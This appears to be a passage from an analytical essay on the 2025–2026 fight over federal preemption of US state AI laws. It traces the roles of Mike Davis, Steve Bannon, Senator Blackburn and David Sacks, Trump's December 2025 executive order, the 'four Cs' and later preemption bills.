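Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists told Nguyen that the defeat was entirely due to Bannon and Davis. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute said that events "basically went down" as the two men had described them on *War Room*. These accounts deserve some weight because the lobbyists had just lost to Bannon and Davis, and Van Beek could have claimed more credit for his own organization. But Van Beek was endorsing the two men's account, and the lobbyists were trying to follow the day's events from outside. Thierer told Nguyen that the situation seemed to change every couple of hours.

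Blackburn's spokesperson, Audrey Cook, disputed that Bannon had persuaded the senator to leave the deal. Her denial is weak evidence, because a senator's office has an obvious reason to deny that a talk show host changed the senator's mind. Bannon had access to Blackburn, since he announced her decision two hours before she did. That does not show that he caused the decision, and the lobbyist's text suggests that word of it had begun to spread four hours before his announcement.

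Transformer gives much of the credit to LawAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Encode, another group that campaigned against the moratorium. It argues that Blackburn accepted the deal because she thought it protected children and creators, and abandoned it when she learned it didn't. That explanation fits her earlier conduct, since she had been asking for the same protections all week and, three days before Davis called Bannon, had already planned to remove the clause. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America likewise told The Markup (2025) that pressure from a wide range of advocacy groups was key.

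Blackburn's choice of words is slight evidence that Davis and Bannon influenced her. She spoke of "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals" when she accepted the deal and of "kids, creators, and conservatives" when she rejected it. LawAI's analysis did not mention conservatives, but Davis had spent the previous week warning that AI companies would silence them. Blackburn is a conservative herself and needed no one to suggest the word, but by using it she added the populist right's argument.

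LawAI's analysis undercut Blackburn's case for accepting the deal, which gave her a reason to leave it. Bannon and Davis made leaving easier by promising her the support of an audience that might otherwise have blamed her for obstructing Trump's bill. The available evidence can't show whether the analysis or the promise of support would have been enough on its own. It does not support the lobbyists' claim that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible.

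The evidence about Trump is thinner. In AP's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*, Davis said he had texted Trump directly and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. But he told Nguyen that he had spoken to "the key people in the Trump administration", and Transformer reported that he claimed to have spoken to Trump. These accounts could all be true, but Davis is the source for each of them.

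Trump had another reason to keep quiet. He wanted Congress to pass the budget bill by 4 July, and an argument over AI could have delayed it. When AP asked about Sacks after the vote, the White House said only that Trump was "fully supportive" of the version the Senate had passed.

The pressure of the previous weeks also mattered, because Blackburn could not have removed the clause without other Republicans. Heritage, Republican governors and attorneys general had already opposed it, the governors while supporting the rest of the bill. Greene's threat to vote against the final version was serious because the House had passed its version by a single vote. Thierer doubted that Republicans would defy Trump, who had just driven Tillis into retirement. Still, keeping the moratorium would have put Trump's main legislation at some risk in the House over a clause that had little to do with taxes or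 spending.

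## Later attempts to override state AI laws, and the terms Davis accepted

After losing in July 2025, supporters of the moratorium needed another bill that Congress could not easily refuse to pass, and in November they chose the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Trump publicly backed the idea that month. He declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, in a remark quoted by WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation.

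### The defense bill

*Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) reported that the clause's exact wording was still unknown as late as 2 December. Senate Majority Leader John Thune had said only that it should leave states "some role" while recognizing the importance of interstate commerce. That could have meant something much narrower than the ten-year ban.

Davis attacked Cruz's effort in a Fox News opinion article on 4 December, but it had already failed. According to Neenan (2025) in *Scalise*, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had told reporters two days earlier that the defense bill would not include a moratorium. The final text omitted it, as Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *NDAA Lands, Trump Eyes AI Preemption* noted.

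The article therefore came too late to stop the provision, though Davis's wider campaign may have helped stop it. He had publicly opposed preemption since at least November. According to South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*, he later said on *War Room* that the Article III Project and the show's policy team had helped stop the provision.

The Senate's voting rules may also explain the outcome. Unlike a reconciliation bill, the defense bill needed 60 votes to end debate. Democrats and Republicans on the Armed Services Committees also had to agree on the wording, as Nguyen explains in *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks*. In July the opponents had needed four Republican senators, but in December the Democrats could have blocked the clause without help from Bannon's audience.

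### The leaked order and the clash with Sacks

While Congress was still negotiating the defense bill, someone leaked a draft executive order from the White House. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot forbid a state to pass or enforce a law, so the draft relied on pressure. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* described its main instructions:

- The attorney general would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, partly on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce.
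- The Commerce Department would set conditions on the remaining broadband money, and other agencies would review their own grants to states with conflicting AI laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
- Sacks and the White House's legislative affairs director would draft a recommendation to Congress for a federal framework that preempts state law.

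The Verge reported that one section would have let the government withhold any federal funding, including highway money and education grants as well as broadband grants. Charlie Bullock, co-author of LawAI's analysis of the June compromise, told the site that a state might eventually win its money back in court, but that the case would take a long time and the threat alone might deter legislators from regulating AI.

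The draft also gave Sacks a role in most of the agencies' work. Nguyen reported that the draft would have bypassed the White House's science and technology office. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was already under scrutiny for advising the government on an industry in which he invested. According to NPR (2025), he replied on his podcast that he had given up positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the federal ethics office had approved his waivers.

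Davis was among the conservatives who called preemption a bailout for Big Tech. His quarrel with Sacks culminated in a debate in November, according to AlterNet's *'Going to fight like hell'* (2026), which summarizes a CNN report by Steve Contorno. Contorno said that the opposition "created a bunch of problems for Sacks and Trump's agenda" that year. AlterNet's summary does not describe what either man argued or show what the debate settled.

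### The order of 11 December

When the final defense bill came out without the clause, Trump promised to sign an order within days. *War Room* went back to the methods it had used in June. Joe Allen, the show's AI commentator, warned that Republicans would "get wrecked" if they handed the future to technology executives.

Conservatives also tried to change the order's contents. According to Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order*, two alternative drafts reached the White House that week, written with some input from right-leaning groups that work on AI and family issues. One made "human flourishing" the main aim of national AI policy and would have created a working group of federal and state officials, with the National Governors Association as a co-chair. The other targeted only "woke" state AI laws, meaning those that allegedly discriminate by race, sex or another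 protected characteristic. Axios did not credit Davis with writing either draft.

Trump signed his own version on 11 December, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) called the populists' effort a failure. The final order kept the litigation task force and the conditions on broadband money. Bannon told Axios that Sacks had misled the president. Sacks defended the order the next day in terms close to Cruz's in June, saying that "50 different states running in 50 different directions" would be hard on startups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025).

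The order contained one concession that the leaked draft lacked. Section 8(b) listed subjects on which the White House would not ask Congress to preempt state law: child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), the states' own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". There is no evidence of who obtained this concession. The populists had been lobbying, but the White House had also asked several Republican governors for their views.

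Pfefferkorn points out in *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws* that the exception for child safety formally limits only the recommendation to Congress. If a state forbade chatbots to give minors accurate information about methods of suicide, the White House could not propose that Congress override the law. But no exception in the order would stop the Justice Department from suing the state, or the Commerce Department from counting the law against it when awarding broadband money. The order specifically objected to state laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs", as this law would.

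Pfefferkorn still expected officials to leave child-safety laws alone. She argued that suing a state for protecting children would look terrible. The task force would also have too few staff to challenge every state AI law, so she thought it would concentrate on broad ones such as those of Colorado and California. Her reasoning about officials' priorities is plausible, but a state could not have relied on section 8(b) as a defense in court.

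### Where the four Cs came from

The order also described the federal law that Trump wanted Congress to pass. It would ensure that "children are protected, censorship is prevented, copyright is respected, and communities are safeguarded". Davis's version of this list is the "four Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities.

Blackburn named three of the four groups in her statement of 30 June 2025, when she warned that Big Tech would exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Davis had already made arguments about all three. The fourth group, communities, came later, and in this debate the word mostly refers to towns near data centers and households that might pay more for electricity because of them.

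It is unclear who first called them the four Cs. Senator Blackburn wrote of "what I call the 4 Cs" in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Blackburn, 2026), an article of 27 April. But Davis had used the phrase in March, when he endorsed her bill. He also used it in the *War Room* appearance that South Shore Press described. That article is undated, but the appearance was probably during the winter, since Davis said he had helped keep the clause out of the defense bill and that legislative drafts were circulating. Davis may therefore have been the first to use the phrase, though Blackburn has the earlier claim to the list of three.

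On *War Room*, Davis said that technology companies had first wanted "total amnesty" and now accepted that any federal law had to address the four Cs. He was negotiating with Trump's AI team, including Sacks. The order supports part of his account, because it named all four as goals for a federal law, but it does not show that the companies had accepted any particular rule.

The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. The Institute for Family Studies' *Four ‘C’heers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* says it reaffirmed Trump's commitment to the four Cs. The institute, a conservative group that campaigns for limits on AI companies, also acknowledges that the framework gave only high-level guidelines and left the details to Congress. Blackburn counted six objectives in the framework, so the four Cs were one way to summarize it.

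A promise to protect creators suggests that AI companies need creators' permission to train on their work, or at least owe them payment, but a promise that "copyright is respected" is compatible with the view that copyright law already allows companies to train on that work for free. Davis and the White House could therefore agree on the slogan without agreeing on whether companies need permission or owe payment.

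### Blackburn's federal rulebook

Blackburn filled in the details with a draft she released in March 2026, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The name is an acronym whose full version includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". The draft has 17 titles, many of them taken from earlier bills, and most of its main provisions fit under the four Cs:

- For children, it would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors. It would also require platforms to take reasonable care that features such as endless scrolling do not harm young users, a duty taken from the Kids Online Safety Act.
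- For creators, it would let people sue companies that train AI on their data or copyrighted work without explicit consent. It would also create liability for distributing unauthorized AI copies of an artist's voice or likeness, a rule based on Tennessee's ELVIS Act.
- For conservatives, it would require outside audits of AI systems for political bias. It would also end Section 230, the platforms' liability shield, over two years.
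- For communities, it would make data center operators pay for the energy and water infrastructure they need. Companies would also have to report jobs lost to AI every quarter.

Another title would create a federal product liability standard for AI. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and private citizens could sue over a defective design or a failure to warn of danger. The Institute for Family Studies thought this largely matched existing state law. The title would settle one of the main doubts about the 2025 moratorium, whether an injured person could still go to court.

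Davis endorsed the draft without reservation. In a statement from the Article III Project, he urged Congress to pass it "without delay" and said that Blackburn had worked on it "in coordination with" Sacks. Four months earlier, Davis and Sacks had been on opposite sides. The evidence that Sacks helped with the bill comes from Davis. In her April article, Blackburn thanks a long list of supporters but does not mention Sacks.

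The bill would impose substantial regulation. Its bias tests cover discrimination based on protected characteristics, and Blackburn added political affiliation to the list. In 2025, Cruz attacked Colorado's AI law for imposing a duty to prevent discrimination, and Blackburn's bill would impose a related duty nationwide. Government-mandated audits of political bias could also face the free speech objections raised against the Texas and Florida social media laws. Davis dismissed the bill's opponents as "Big Tech-funded front groups", which does not answer either point.

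Supporters of the bill explained what companies would have to do much more clearly than which state laws it would override. Blackburn promised "one rulebook", but neither her article nor the Institute for Family Studies' account of the bill lists those laws. Federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or a single standard that they may not exceed. New York's SAFE for Kids Act could remain in force under a federal minimum. Under a single standard, New York might have to replace its parental consent rule with the federal duty of care.

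Blackburn was still calling the bill a discussion draft at the end of April. Her coalition included the main trade groups for music and film, parents whose children had died after online abuse, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied against the moratorium. None of this produced a law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list that the law firm updated on 3 August, shows only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act against non-consensual sexual images, which Trump signed before the moratorium fight ended.

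### Did Davis abandon states' rights?

Many of Davis's allies objected to preemption because they wanted states to govern themselves. Critics could therefore accuse him of abandoning that principle by supporting a national rulebook once he had a say in it.

The charge is mostly wrong about what he had promised. In December 2025 he said Congress could override state AI laws if it provided federal safeguards. He repeated this on *War Room*, saying companies that wanted preemption would "have to deal with" the four Cs. He also conceded that conflicting state laws could be a problem, particularly any that forced companies to build bias into their algorithms. Blackburn's bill would impose extensive federal rules, so it was not the "AI amnesty" he had campaigned against.

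But in June 2025, when it suited his case, Davis had praised state attorneys general and defended the Florida and Texas social media laws. A federal rulebook could weaken the states' power to enforce such laws, depending on how Congress wrote it. Davis valued state laws as protection against companies he distrusted and was willing to trade them for federal protection. He did not say in his endorsement which ones he would give up.

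Someone who cares about self-government would have reason to object even to a strong federal law. The Institute for Family Studies reported that voters opposed preemption of state AI laws by three to one, although the institute was campaigning on the issue and the figure is weak evidence of how people would judge a bill with strict rules. Davis's terms are also risky in practice because a later Congress or administration could weaken the federal rules, and the states might no longer have the power to replace them.

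### The Justice Department and OpenAI

On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department cast doubt on the promise to creators by siding with OpenAI in copyright lawsuits brought by the New York Times and other newspapers. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a filing that gives the government's view on other parties' litigation, opened with the country's interest in a strong and competitive AI industry. The filing appeared to be the government's first intervention in the lawsuits over AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

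The department argued that training a model on copyrighted work is fair use because it is new and transformative. Axios reported that the department did not extend the argument to everything a model produces. A court could therefore accept the department's view of training and still hold OpenAI liable if ChatGPT reproduced an article.

Four days later Davis published *The Trump DOJ should withdraw its statement of interest* (2026) on the Fox News site. The request was consistent with his 2025 position on copyright and followed from the bill he had endorsed. Blackburn wanted companies to get explicit consent before training on someone's work, while the department told the court that the law generally did not require consent.

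Publishers also attacked the filing. Vivek Shah, chief executive of the publisher Ziff Davis, called its reasoning muddled. Axios noted that the department argued that enforcing licenses would be cumbersome but took no position on whether a licensing system was feasible. Techdirt, a technology site that has long supported a broad reading of fair use, agreed with the department on that doctrine in *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026), though it distrusted the department itself.

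The filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, according to Axios's sources, so it may have been the work of a few senior officials rather than a policy the whole administration had agreed on. Still, Axios reported no withdrawal when it covered the filing on 19 September, two weeks after Davis's article. The filing does not bind the court, though it may influence the judge.

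This dispute concerned copyright, which is already federal, rather than state law. Davis also had fewer ways to influence it than he'd had with the moratorium. *War Room* viewers could call senators before a vote, but they have no comparable way to influence a judge, and only the Justice Department could withdraw its filing.

### Preemption at the end of 2026

The most direct successor to the moratorium in 2026 was a draft bill that Jay Obernolte, one of the moratorium's main House sponsors, released on 4 June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. WLF calls it the Great American AI Act. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would bar states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose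 AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, adds that it would write existing federal AI programs into law.

The draft goes further than the 2025 ban in one respect, since that ban covered only enforcement. But its scope looks much narrower, because it is about how companies develop models, while the 2025 text covered almost any automated decision. New York's rules for social media feeds would have a good chance of surviving, since they govern how platforms use an algorithm. State laws that require safety plans from the developers of the most powerful models would be the obvious targets.

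This plan is not amnesty by Davis's definition, because it would pair the bar on state laws with federal duties. It probably does not meet his other condition, since rules on catastrophic risk do little for artists or for children using chatbots. An AI safety group objected that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

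Congress had still not passed a general law overriding state AI rules by early December 2026. WLF had argued in June that any such law would need a bipartisan compromise, and the November elections did not make compromise easier. Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation but their bills would have to survive a veto from a president who preferred light regulation.

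The argument has continued since the president's order of December 2025. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since then and maintains that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Some critics of the moratorium nevertheless want the federal government to take the lead. Mackenzie Arnold, who co-wrote the LawAI analysis that undercut the Blackburn-Cruz deal, now argues in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) that Congress, not the states, must control a technology so important to national security and foreign relations.

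Davis gave his most recent known terms for such a law on *War Room*. He said that if Congress does not address the four Cs, there is "no path to federal preemption", and "we'll stop it again."
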